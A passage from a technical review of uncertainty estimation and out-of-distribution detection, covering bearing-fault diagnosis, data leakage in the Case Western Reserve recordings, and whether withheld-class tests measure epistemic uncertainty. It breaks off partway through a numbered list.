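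Some networks diagnose very noisy recordings well. In *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Bearings*, a 2025 paper, a network designed to resist noise correctly diagnosed 91.8% of the Case Western Reserve recordings at −6 dB, which is noisier than anything in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues' network, which has wide first filters, correctly diagnosed about 65%, and ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, about half. These figures may not hold for the four models in the comparison, and the split between training and test data may have inflated them. Still, they suggest that many bursts remain easy to diagnose at 5 dB, where the noise has a third of the signal's power.

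*OpenOOD v1.5* has a setting with the opposite rule, where a detector should accept altered examples of known classes as in-distribution. Under that rule, the 52.1% of slightly noisy bursts that De2 flagged would be its false-alarm rate, and the dropout network's 18.5% would be the better result.

The right rule depends on whether the diagnosis is still correct, but Jalayer and colleagues don't report diagnostic accuracy for the noisy bursts. The low rates may mean that a model failed to flag its errors, or that it made few. Their conclusions that slight noise "hinders" detection and that ensembles handle it better are therefore open to question. The finding that entropy rises with the strength of the noise still holds, because it doesn't depend on how one labels the bursts.

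### What counts as an unseen fault

One of the six scenarios withholds the healthy class, so the model trains only on five kinds of damage. This scenario is unlikely to arise in a factory, where healthy recordings are usually the easiest to get. It still has a large effect on the averages, because the dropout and Bayesian networks had their lowest scores on it. Excluding this scenario shrinks De2's lead over the dropout network with the quartile threshold from 26 points to 20.

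The healthy recordings may also differ from the others in sampling rate, which has nothing to do with damage. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, found the healthy recordings available only at 48,000 readings per second and reduced them to 12,000 to match the fault recordings. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues found the same rate by comparing file lengths. Jalayer and colleagues describe all their data as recorded at 12,000 readings per second and mention no conversion. Without one, 512 readings would cover 43 milliseconds of a faulty bearing, more than a full turn of the shaft, but only 11 milliseconds of a healthy one, and a model could recognise the healthy class by its time scale.

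Three of the other scenarios withhold the same kind of fault, a pit in the bearing's outer ring, in different positions. The outer ring doesn't turn, so the pit stays in place, and Case Western Reserve University's *Apparatus & Procedures* explains that its position relative to the part of the bearing that carries the load directly affects the vibration. The experimenters therefore recorded outer-ring faults in three positions, and Jalayer and colleagues made each position a class. When they withhold one, the model has still learned the same kind of damage from the other two. An engineer would replace the bearing even if the model confused two positions.

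The dropout network flagged two of these classes more easily than any others, and all three far more easily than ball faults, even though very similar faults remained in the training data. The positions may produce very different vibrations. The researchers do not specify whether they combined several pit sizes in a class. If they did, damage size could also play a part, because Case Western Reserve University's list of recordings includes pits 0.014 inches wide only in the centered position.

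That leaves the inner ring and the ball as the only scenarios in which a whole type of damage is missing. With the quartile threshold, the models flagged these averages for the two:

| Model | Inner ring and ball, average |
|---|---|
| Dropout network | 68.2% |
| Bayesian network | 72.5% |
| De1 | 96.7% |
| De2 | 94.5% |

Both ensembles keep a clear lead, but De2 is no longer ahead of De1. Two classes give weak support for a general claim about unseen faults, and the results on ball faults are hard to interpret. Rosa and colleagues cite an analysis by Smith and Randall, who applied three established diagnostic techniques to these recordings and found most of the ball faults difficult or impossible to diagnose. A model may be unsure about such a recording because the fault left little trace in it, whether or not the training data included ball faults.

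### Near-copies in the test data

The most serious problem is that the training and test data overlap. Jalayer and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the bursts to training, although neighbouring bursts share 312 of their 512 readings. For a familiar class, about 91% of test bursts therefore have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. About 49% have both, so the network has trained on every reading in them.

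This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the training data makes a test easier than the task it is meant to represent. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows how misleading it can be, using bearing recordings from NASA. A network scored 99.9% when the researchers split overlapping windows at random, and 21.7% when they shuffled the individual rows before cutting the windows. Guessing among the four classes would give 25%. The gap overstates the effect of leakage, because shuffling the rows also destroys the order of the readings. Neighbouring windows also shared all but one time step, a much larger overlap than between the bursts of Jalayer and colleagues.

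Removing the overlap would not be enough, because two bursts from one recording share the same bearing, machine assembly and background vibration. A network can learn to recognise the bearing and recall its label. Researchers have therefore tried splits that keep each damaged bearing entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Rosa and colleagues report two such experiments on the Case Western Reserve recordings. Hendriks and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 95% to 53% when they split the data by pit size, which separates the bearings, instead of by motor load, which leaves the same bearings in both sets. Abburi and colleagues found a drop from 85.8% to 69.5% for a simpler classifier when they split the data by bearing instead of at random.

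These drops have another possible cause. A split by bearing leaves fewer bearings for training, which would make a network worse even without leakage. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, ruled this out by keeping the trained network fixed and changing only the test data:

1. They trained a network on three recordings, one each of an inner-ring, outer-ring and ball fault, with the same pit size and load.
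2. They tested it on the same three bearings at other loads.
3. They tested it again on bearings with other pit sizes, which it had never encountered.
4. They repeated this for all twelve combinations of size and load.

The average AUROC for recognising the type of fault was 100% on the familiar bearings and 63% on the new ones, where 50% is chance. The new bearings also had pits of a different size, which may account for some of the drop. But Smith and Randall found that pit size mattered less than how the machine was reassembled after each bearing change.

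In the same experiment, the network also scored 100% when Vieira and colleagues trained it on the first 80% of each recording and tested it on the rest. Jalayer and colleagues shuffled segments at random, which Vieira and colleagues call the most severe case of this kind of leakage. Earlier reviewers had found that 40 of 41 studies using the Case Western Reserve data were open to such bias. Of 18 bearing studies from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues checked, eight split the data at random, nine split by operating condition, and one did not explain its split.

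None of these experiments measured uncertainty, so the size of the effect on the flagging rates is unknown. The familiar test bursts are close to what the networks have memorised, so their entropies are very low, which would explain thresholds as low as 0.0001. The validation bursts are also close to the memorised data, so the quartile threshold is too low as well. On a new bearing with a familiar fault, entropy would probably be higher, and the models would raise many more false alarms than the 9% to 15% in the study.

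The high detection rates are also harder to interpret because bursts from withheld classes usually come from bearings absent from the training data, while almost all familiar bursts come from bearings in it. De2 may have flagged 97.5% of the bursts from withheld classes because the fault was new, because the bearing was new, or both. The noise scenarios don't have this ambiguity, since the clean and noisy bursts come from the same recordings.

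The ranking of the models is also unreliable, even though all four had the same split. Vieira and colleagues showed this with artificial data for 48 bearings, where the highest possible accuracy on new bearings was known to be 90.3% (a Bayes risk of 9.7%). With leakage, logistic regression scored above that limit and beat a small decision tree because it was better at memorising. On new bearings, the tree did better once the training data included at least four bearings. It is not known whether De2 also owes some of its lead to memorising.

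The Case Western Reserve data could be used to test whether De2 detects new types of fault or mostly new bearings, at least for the inner-ring and ball faults. An experimenter could train the models on pits of 0.007 and 0.021 inches, withhold one type of fault, and add 0.014-inch pits of the other types to the test data as familiar faults on new bearings. If De2 flagged those nearly as often as the withheld fault, it would mostly be detecting new bearings. The healthy class would still be a problem, because the dataset has only one pair of healthy bearings, and Rosa and colleagues point out that any split of the pair's joint recordings leaks information between the training and test data.

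## Does a withheld class raise epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty alone?

Some researchers, unlike Jalayer and colleagues, have calculated both uncertainty estimates on withheld classes. If withholding a class works as intended, the epistemic estimate should be higher on that class than on the familiar ones, while the aleatoric estimate should not help to tell them apart. A model that was not trained on a class cannot have learned how noisy that class's examples are, so its aleatoric estimate should be arbitrary there, with an AUROC close to 0.5 for detecting the class.

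### Leaving out each class in turn

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They withheld each class in turn from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, and used each uncertainty estimate as a score for detecting the withheld class.

They collected predictions using dropout with 50 passes, DropConnect (which switches off single weights instead of whole units), Flipout (a Bayesian network that randomly perturbs the weights of its last layers) and deep ensembles of ten networks. They split the uncertainty both with the usual entropy decomposition and with a method they call Gaussian logits, in which the network outputs a mean and a variance for each class's raw score. The average variance across the sampled networks represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread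 of the means between networks represents epistemic uncertainty. To turn either uncertainty into a single number, they drew many raw scores from a normal distribution with the corresponding variance, passed them through softmax, averaged the results and took the entropy.

These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Entropy split: aleatoric | Entropy split: epistemic | Gaussian split: aleatoric | Gaussian split: epistemic |
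|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.644 | 0.642 |
| DropConnect | 0.657 | 0.658 | 0.650 | 0.657 |
| Flipout | 0.625 | 0.579 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.689 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.709 |

The aleatoric estimate detects the removed class about as well as the epistemic one does, and clearly better with Flipout and the entropy split. None of the epistemic estimates is a strong detector.

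The researchers repeated the test on pictures of clothing, a small table of wine measurements and brain recordings of people imagining movements. With the entropy split, the aleatoric estimate had the higher AUROC in 12 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset. The largest gap was on the wine data, where dropout scored 0.943 with the aleatoric estimate and 0.670 with the epistemic one. On the brain recordings, the aleatoric estimates stayed near 0.5, but so did the epistemic ones, so both were little better than chance at detecting the missing movement.

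The Gaussian split did a little better, with the epistemic estimate ahead in nine of 16 combinations. Its aleatoric estimates were still far above 0.5 on everything except the brain recordings, partly because both of the method's entropies start from the same mean scores. If those scores are nearly equal for two classes, both estimates will be high regardless of the variances.

De Jong and colleagues left this test out of their summary metric, which they calculate from experiments that vary the size of the training set and the share of wrong labels. The aleatoric estimate responded to withheld classes with every method and both ways of splitting uncertainty, so they thought a particular split was unlikely to be the cause and suspected the networks' internal features. They still consider the test useful as part of a wider evaluation. Leaving it out is reasonable if the aim is to rank ways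 of splitting uncertainty, but a good score on the metric is then no evidence that a new class will show up as epistemic uncertainty, which is what an engineer dealing with an unknown fault would want.

### Rectangles and polygons

Wimmer and colleagues ran a smaller test with artificial images. They trained two models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons with three to five corners. One model was a deep ensemble of ten networks. The other used a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of a single trained network. They drew ten sets of weights from that distribution.

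Both models had higher uncertainty estimates on the polygons than on the rectangles. In the Laplace model, almost only the epistemic estimate rose, as expected, while in the ensemble the epistemic and aleatoric estimates both rose. The Laplace model's total uncertainty on the polygons was about five times the ensemble's. The two models had the same training data and polygons, so the difference must come from how each one estimates uncertainty.

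The Laplace model looks better here, but that may be only because it reports most uncertainty as epistemic. Wimmer and colleagues also tested both models on rectangles that were progressively closer to squares. They expected mainly the aleatoric estimate to rise, since a near-square lies between the two classes. This roughly happened with the ensemble, but with the Laplace model most of the increase was again in the epistemic estimate, and the aleatoric estimate barely changed. A method that reports nearly all uncertainty as epistemic will pass any test with a withheld class, so a pass means little without a second test in which the aleatoric estimate should rise. Near-squares are not an ideal second test, though, because the training rectangles were all clearly tall or clearly wide. Near-squares were therefore missing from the training data too, which makes the Laplace model's result defensible.

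The size of the networks matters as well. When Wimmer and colleagues gave each ensemble member more capacity, the aleatoric estimates fell considerably.

### Why both estimates rise

Part of the explanation is a ceiling on entropy. With K classes, the entropy of a prediction cannot exceed log₂ K, which is 1 bit for two classes. Since the epistemic estimate is the total minus the aleatoric estimate,

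epistemic estimate ≤ log₂ K − aleatoric estimate.

If the members' own entropies average 0.8 bits on a two-class problem, the epistemic estimate cannot exceed 0.2 bits, even if the training data contain nothing like the input.

Wimmer and colleagues apply this decomposition to a model that has learned nothing. Suppose every probability of "worn" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The average probability is one half, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The entropy averaged over these probabilities is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits for the epistemic estimate. All of this model's uncertainty comes from ignorance, but the decomposition classifies almost three quarters of it as aleatoric. The share grows with the number of classes. For nine classes, as in CIFAR-10 with one class withheld, the same calculation gives an aleatoric estimate of 2.64 bits out of 3.17, or 83%.

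With two classes, the epistemic estimate reaches its maximum of 1 bit only if half the models give "worn" a probability of 1 and the other half give it a probability of 0. Wimmer and colleagues point out that someone with this split belief is not completely ignorant, because they have ruled out every probability in between. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models more than it measures ignorance.

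They also doubt that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Ideal measures would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum before a model has any data. If both have the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even for a fair coin flip. With ideal measures, the difference could therefore be at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

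The ceiling explains why the epistemic estimate can be low on a new class. The aleatoric estimate rises for a different reason. It averages the members' entropies on the assumption that one of the members is right, but on a withheld class none of them can be, because the correct answer is not among their outputs. The motor classifier from earlier, with two members, has the classes "healthy" and "worn". On a familiar recording both members might predict (0.98, 0.02), which gives an aleatoric estimate of 0.14 bits and an epistemic estimate of zero. A cracked rotor resembles neither class closely, so the members might predict (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). The aleatoric estimate then rises more than the epistemic one, to 0.80 bits compared with 0.19, for a total of 0.99 bits.

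This example also shows a flaw in the expectation of an AUROC near 0.5. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023), a review of work on medical signals, notes that under maximal epistemic uncertainty every value of aleatoric uncertainty becomes equally likely. The aleatoric estimate would then be meaningless, but it can still detect a withheld class well. Suppose the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 bits for familiar inputs and between 0 and 1 bit for withheld ones. A withheld input then has an 80% chance of scoring above every familiar input. Otherwise, it has an even chance of scoring above a randomly chosen familiar input, so the AUROC is 0.9. An AUROC of 0.5 would require the estimates for the withheld class to be about as low as those for the familiar classes, and there is no reason to expect that.

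De Jong and colleagues favor another explanation, called feature collapse. A network's early layers turn an image into a shorter list of numbers, its features, and the last layers use these to calculate the class probabilities. Training preserves information that helps separate the known classes but does nothing to preserve the rest. A network trained to distinguish dogs from horses may therefore give a deer almost the same features as a horse. The last layers then cannot tell the two animals apart, and both uncertainty estimates stay low. If the deer's features instead fall where those of some dogs and horses overlapped in training, all the sampled networks will give a similar, evenly divided prediction, and the decomposition will classify the uncertainty as aleatoric.

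Feature collapse would also explain why the ensemble did best on CIFAR-10. The researchers applied dropout, DropConnect and Flipout only near the end of the network, so each of those models made all its predictions for an image from the same features. Each ensemble member learned its own features, so an image may have features like a horse's in one member but not in another.

However, de Jong and colleagues offered feature collapse as an interpretation without examining the features. It fits the modest AUROCs on photographs well, but not the results on wine. If the features of the withheld wine had collapsed onto those of the others, the AUROCs would have been near 0.5. The aleatoric estimates had AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.98, so the networks did respond differently to the withheld wine, and most of the difference appeared as aleatoric uncertainty. The wine data have only three classes, so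 each network trained on two, which gives the lowest possible ceiling on total entropy. On these data, the ceiling and the averaging are more likely causes than feature collapse.

### Unfamiliar heart conditions

Medical recordings give a similarly mixed picture. Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, trained networks to recognize nine kinds of electrocardiogram, eight of them abnormal, using recordings from a Chinese dataset. They then tested the networks on two groups of conditions that were absent from training: 2,214 recordings of heart attacks and 1,553 of hypertrophy, in which parts of the heart are thickened or enlarged. Each method made 15 predictions per recording. These are the AUROCs for telling the new conditions from 687 familiar test recordings:

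| Method | Heart attack: aleatoric | Heart attack: epistemic | Hypertrophy: aleatoric | Hypertrophy: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.450 | 0.719 | 0.529 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.767 | 0.710 | 0.704 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.787 | 0.751 | 0.740 | 0.787 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.776 | 0.764 | 0.730 | 0.794 |

For heart attacks, the aleatoric estimate was the better detector with all four methods, and dropout's epistemic estimate was worse than chance. For hypertrophy, the epistemic estimate was better with every method except dropout. The conclusion about which estimate responds to missing knowledge could therefore depend on which of the two groups was tested.

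Because a patient can have several conditions at once, these networks made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each of the nine labels. They could predict "no" for all nine, rather than having to divide a fixed amount of probability between the known classes. The researchers calculated an entropy for each label and added them up. The aleatoric estimate still rose on new conditions, so the lack of a "none of these" option cannot be the only cause of the rise. Each label's entropy remains capped at 1 bit.

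The study has a complication, because the recordings of new conditions came from a German dataset. A high score could therefore reflect different equipment, patients or labelling habits as well as an unfamiliar disease. Another of the study's results helps to separate these. Barandas and colleagues used the variance of the ensemble's predictions, another epistemic measure, and set a threshold that rejected 15% of the training recordings. The threshold then rejected these shares of the test recordings:

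| Test recordings | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Chinese, familiar conditions | 20.7% |
| German, familiar conditions | 31.7% |
| German, heart attack | 63.4% |
| German, hypertrophy | 66.6% |

The change of dataset raises the rate by 11 points, and the new conditions raise it by more than another 30. Some of the German recordings with familiar conditions also had unfamiliar ones, so the effect of the dataset alone may be less than 11 points. The epistemic measure therefore responds to unfamiliar disease. There are no matching figures for the aleatoric estimate, and the change of dataset may account for more of its AUROC.

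The best result for the epistemic estimate comes from Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues (2023), in *Bringing uncertainty quantification to the extreme-edge with memristor-based Bayesian neural networks*. They trained a Bayesian network on healthy heartbeats and eight types of arrhythmia, and stored 50 sampled versions of it in memristors, electronic components that hold a weight as an electrical resistance. In testing, they added a ninth type of arrhythmia. Unlike de Jong and colleagues, they expected both the epistemic and the aleatoric estimate to be high on the withheld class.

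Both estimates were high for unfamiliar heartbeats, those of the type withheld from training. The aleatoric estimate was above 0.5 for 97% of the misclassified and unfamiliar heartbeats, and for 38% of the correctly classified ones. The epistemic estimate was much more specific to the withheld type. It was above 0.5 for 98% of the unfamiliar heartbeats and below 0.5 for 97% of the familiar ones, correctly classified or not. Its AUROC for detecting the withheld type was 0.99.

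This argument supports a weaker expectation, that the epistemic estimate stays low on ambiguous familiar inputs. The aleatoric estimate does not have to stay low on new ones, because a doctor could look at the epistemic estimate first. If it is high, the heartbeat is probably of a new type. If it is low and the aleatoric estimate is high, the heartbeat is probably familiar but ambiguous. The usual AUROC is a poor check of this expectation, because most of the familiar inputs in the comparison are easy. Comparing the withheld class only with familiar inputs that the model misclassifies would be a harder and more relevant test.

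Bonnet and colleagues withheld only one type of heartbeat, however, which is a concern given how much the results for heart attacks and hypertrophy differ. The figure of 0.99 also comes from a single hardware network. When the researchers trained a software version ten times, the average was 0.95, and when they simulated weights from another kind of memory component, it was 0.82.

### Is the test or the estimate at fault?

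There is some evidence that deep ensembles separate the two uncertainties. With the entropy split, their epistemic estimate scored higher than their aleatoric one on CIFAR-10 (0.701 to 0.689) and on pictures of clothing (0.787 to 0.780). These margins are small, and de Jong and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs. On the wine data the aleatoric estimate scored higher, and the averages over all four datasets were practically equal, at 0.741 for the epistemic estimate and 0.743 for the aleatoric one. With the Gaussian split, the epistemic estimate had a somewhat larger advantage, averaging 0.755 to the aleatoric estimate's 0.737.

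A stronger defense of the test is that withholding a class may raise only epistemic uncertainty, as intended, even when the estimates respond wrongly. A sharp photograph of a cat is no more ambiguous because a network has never been trained on cats. Its true aleatoric uncertainty is still low, so a rise in the estimate is an error that the test has revealed. Wimmer and colleagues' arguments support this defense, since they predict much of the failure from the formula alone.

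But this defense holds only if the withheld class is easy to recognize once a model has trained on it. That is likely for cats but much less likely for the ball faults in the bearing data, which are hard to diagnose, so a high aleatoric estimate for them could be correct. Comparing a withheld class with the other classes cannot show whether the estimate is correct, because the comparison mixes the effect of withholding the class with how hard the class already was.

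A control model avoids the problem. Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues show this in *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models* (2024), using seven years of data from 29 areas on weekly deliveries of industrial gas. They divided the data into three subsets with low, medium and high variability. They trained one model on all the training data and a second after removing 98% or 100% of the training data for one subset, then compared the two on the same test data.

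The second model, trained without 98% of the medium-variability data, made larger errors on that subset, as it should. Its aleatoric estimate did not change significantly. An indicator of the epistemic share of the uncertainty rose significantly with a random forest, dropout and a deep ensemble, but did not rise with evidential learning, which trains a single network to output a distribution over possible predictions. Over eight versions of the experiment on real and artificial data, dropout and ensembles almost always passed, while evidential learning almost always failed. All the methods had low test scores when the missing data came from the low-variability subset.

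This is the clearest case of a removal that raises the epistemic estimate and leaves the aleatoric one alone. However, the models predict a quantity instead of a class, and their uncertainty is measured as variance, which has no upper limit like the log₂ K limit on entropy. A high aleatoric variance therefore doesn't restrict the epistemic variance. In Kendall and Gal's experiments, too, the aleatoric estimate stayed flat on unfamiliar images only when the network predicted a quantity. The missing data were also less unfamiliar than a new class would be. Pasini and colleagues found little difference between removing 98% of a subset and removing all of it, possibly because similar weeks remained in the other two subsets.

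Their design would carry over to classification with almost no extra work. In the bearing comparison, each fault is withheld in one scenario and used for training in the other five, so the networks that could serve as controls already exist. For test recordings of ball faults, an experimenter could compare the average entropy from the ensemble trained without ball faults with that from the five ensembles trained with them. If the average entropy is high in all six, the recordings are probably ambiguous in themselves. If it is high only in the ensemble trained without ball faults, missing knowledge is raising the aleatoric estimate.

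## Is detecting a withheld class the same as measuring epistemic uncertainty?

Testing with a withheld class assumes that a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be high on that class. If even a perfect estimate would be low on some new classes, a method's AUROC, whether good or poor, may not reflect how well it estimates epistemic uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this mismatch is inherent to any classifier trained only on its known classes, and that no small fix will remove it.

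### Dogs that pass for cats and trucks

Their argument, like the explanation of feature collapse, starts from the premise that training only pushes a classifier to learn features that help separate its known classes. If a new class shares the features that mark one of the known classes, the classifier may confidently assign its examples to that class, even if the two look very different to a person.

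Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with small networks trained on parts of CIFAR-10. One network classified airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs and scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image's features lie from the center of the nearest known class, relative to the features' usual spread. The AUROC for detecting the dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely.

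That score measures distance, but the same problem occurred with uncertainty in a second network. This network was trained only on cars and trucks, and it classified clear photographs of dogs as trucks with high confidence. Its confidence on dogs was distributed almost exactly as it was on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

Larger networks do better but still miss many new classes. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on three sets of unfamiliar images. They scored each image by its highest class probability and set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images. On average, the models also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. The largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, still accepted between 45% and 56%, depending on the set.

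A detector can also mistake familiar classes for new ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk, and a network is rightly uncertain which label to give them. Scores based on this uncertainty barely separated these photographs from images of new classes, with AUROCs of around 0.6. Mutual information should help, because it stays low when all the sampled models agree that two labels fit equally well. It would not help with the dogs if all the sampled models agreed on "truck".

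Li and colleagues therefore don't accept ensembles or Bayesian methods as a remedy. These methods measure uncertainty about which known label is right, which shrinks as the training data grow. With unlimited data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its weights and its epistemic uncertainty disappears. Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would then miss new classes.

To illustrate this, they trained a linear last layer on the features of an ImageNet-trained network to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used a Laplace approximation to represent the uncertainty about that layer's weights. As they added training data, the distribution over the weights narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a layer with fixed weights. They make the same argument for deep ensembles but report no such measurement.

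### The best possible detector

Paplhám and colleagues give a formal version of the argument. Let p_id(x) be the density of familiar inputs at x, meaning how common such inputs are, and let p_ood(x) be the density of unfamiliar ones. A detector that flags inputs near x catches unfamiliar inputs in proportion to p_ood(x) and raises false alarms in proportion to p_id(x). To catch as many as possible for a given number of false alarms, it should start with the inputs for which the ratio

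s(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

is highest and work down. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, proves that no other score catches more at any false-alarm rate. The ratio therefore also has the highest possible AUROC.

Regret depends on the labels and the loss, but this ratio includes neither. If someone relabeled all the motor recordings by the day of the week they were made, the classifier's regret would change. The best detector of cracked rotors would stay the same, because the recordings would not have changed.

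The density ratio also depends on the unfamiliar inputs, so a perfect model of the familiar data is not enough for the best detection. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector based only on the familiar distribution would flag inputs far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. The density ratio rises with the input value, so the best detector flags only high values, and its AUROC is 0.92.

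An example with two features shows why epistemic uncertainty can vanish while the ratio does not. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of worn and healthy bearings uses vibration and temperature to tell them apart. Only vibration depends on wear. Temperature averages 50 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C for both classes. Motors with a cracked rotor vibrate like those with worn bearings but run hotter, averaging 65 °C with the same standard deviation.

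The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of "worn", the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "worn" to that of "healthy". The correct weight for temperature is zero, and the classifier can learn this because temperature varies in the training data without affecting the label. The uncertainty about the weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings. It might be about 0.1 per degree with 100 recordings and about 0.01 with 10,000.

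Now the classifier receives a recording of a cracked rotor at 65 °C, with a vibration that gives log-odds of 3 for "worn", or a probability of 0.95. The temperature is 15 degrees above average, so the uncertain weight could move the log-odds by about 1.5 in either direction with 100 training recordings, and by about 0.15 with 10,000. Two sampled models at the ends of these ranges would give the following results:

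| Training recordings | Probability of "worn" from the two models | Mutual information | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 and 0.99 | 0.07 bits | about 170 |
| 10,000 | 0.945 and 0.959 | 0.0007 bits | about 170 |

A hundred times as much data makes the epistemic estimate about a hundred times smaller, and unlimited data would make it zero, but the density ratio doesn't change. A temperature of 65 °C is about 90 times as common among cracked rotors as among familiar motors. The vibration almost doubles that ratio, because half of the familiar motors are healthy and healthy motors rarely vibrate that strongly. A detector that used only temperature would have an AUROC of 0.98, but temperature is the feature that the classifier has learned not to use.

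The result depends on temperature varying in the training data. If every training motor had run at exactly 50 °C, the recordings would contain no information about the temperature weight, and the uncertainty at 65 °C would remain no matter how many recordings there were. A flexible neural network can have a similar problem, since many settings of its weights may fit the data around 50 °C but give different predictions at 65 °C. The claim that epistemic uncertainty vanishes therefore holds when the training data determine the model's prediction for the new input. This is most likely for a simple model, such as the linear layer in Li and colleagues' experiment.

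It is less clear how far this holds for deep ensembles. In *probly*, a paper on a software package for uncertainty estimation, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Deep ensembles were clearly better than a single network at detecting images from outside ImageNet, which showed textures, plants and animals. The ensemble members evidently still disagreed in ways that helped detection after that much training.

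Sparse training data and high regret can also occur in different places. Paplhám and colleagues built a regression problem with a single input, where they knew the true function, the noise and the density of the training data. The true function oscillated quickly in one region, the training data were sparse in another, and the noise was strong in a third. The best OOD detector flagged the region with sparse data, while the best score for regret flagged a different set of inputs, those where the model's prediction was wrong. A model can be right despite having little data in a region if the function there is simple, and it can be wrong where data are plentiful if the function is too complicated for it.

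### Could a new class be aleatoric?

A minority go further and argue that a new class is not a case of epistemic uncertainty at all. The motor classifier has no "cracked rotor" output, so it misclassifies every motor with that fault, whatever its weights. If the loss is the chance of a wrong answer, even the best weights have a loss of 1. Because no choice of weights can lower this error, it is irreducible, and irreducible error is aleatoric. The definition of "data uncertainty" by Zhou, Chen and colleagues includes mismatches caused by a new class, so it leads to the same classification.

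The argument works for a fixed list of labels, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definitions assume a fixed setting. But an engineer who can record some cracked rotors, add a label and retrain the classifier could remove the error with more data, so for that engineer it is more useful to call the error epistemic. The correct uncertainty estimate also depends on which labels are allowed. With only "healthy" and "worn", low epistemic uncertainty on the cracked rotor may be correct, because the classifier has nothing more to learn about choosing between them. If a "cracked" label can be added, the classifier clearly still has a class to learn.

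### Do the two tests favor the same methods?

The difference between detecting new classes and measuring epistemic uncertainty would matter little in practice if the same methods were best at both. Paplhám and colleagues checked this with fourteen methods, including dropout, deep ensembles and a Laplace approximation. They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic estimates detected OOD images, and again by how well the estimates identified regret, which they calculated from images that several people had labeled. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

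On CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with about fifty labels per image, the correlation was 0.18 when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, and 0.04 when they came from less similar collections. On eight further datasets, with subjects such as plankton and tree species, the median correlation was 0.21. That median excludes three of the eight, because their regret rankings changed too much between training runs. The rankings agreed better on photographs of faces labeled with people's guesses of age, where the correlation was 0.64 for similar OOD images, such as drawings and dolls, and 0.47 for less similar ones.

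These correlations are imprecise because they compare only fourteen methods. Two unrelated rankings of fourteen methods would have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in fifteen, so the 0.18 on CIFAR-10H doesn't rule out moderate agreement. But random differences between training runs don't explain the low correlation. The regret rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.93 on CIFAR-10H, and the rankings for near and far OOD images had a correlation of 0.92.

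The correlations also depend on the choice of loss. The CIFAR-10H figures are for log loss. With two other losses, one based on squared differences between probabilities and one that counts wrong answers, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. A benchmark's OOD ranking may therefore be a better guide for some losses than for others, even though the detection task doesn't involve a loss.

The two rankings are also based on different images. Paplhám and colleagues measured regret on familiar classes, while detection depends on how the estimates for unfamiliar images compare with those for familiar ones. A method could estimate its avoidable error well on familiar images and badly on new ones, or the reverse. The weak correlations are good evidence against using OOD detection to choose a method for finding avoidable errors on familiar classes, but they don't show whether the estimates were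 right on the unfamiliar images.

### Red wine and white wine

An experiment with wine data comes closer to answering that, because the true epistemic uncertainty is known for the unfamiliar inputs too. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, used eleven chemical measurements from real wines but generated the target values, which let them calculate that uncertainty. They trained 19 methods on white wines and tested whether each one's epistemic estimate was higher for red wines than for white wines it had not trained on. They then compared the resulting ranking of methods with the ranking from their main benchmark, which checks the estimates directly against the truth.

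They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which for two rankings is 1 if they are identical and 0.5 if they have no association. With all the wines, W was 0.89, equivalent to a Spearman correlation of 0.78. The OOD test was a good proxy in this case, but it was very easy. Red wines are so far from the white ones that the Mahalanobis distance alone detected them with an AUROC of 0.98.

Wizgall and colleagues then removed this advantage in four steps:

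1. They calculated each wine's distance from the white training wines.
2. They sorted the red and white test wines into 20 bins by distance.
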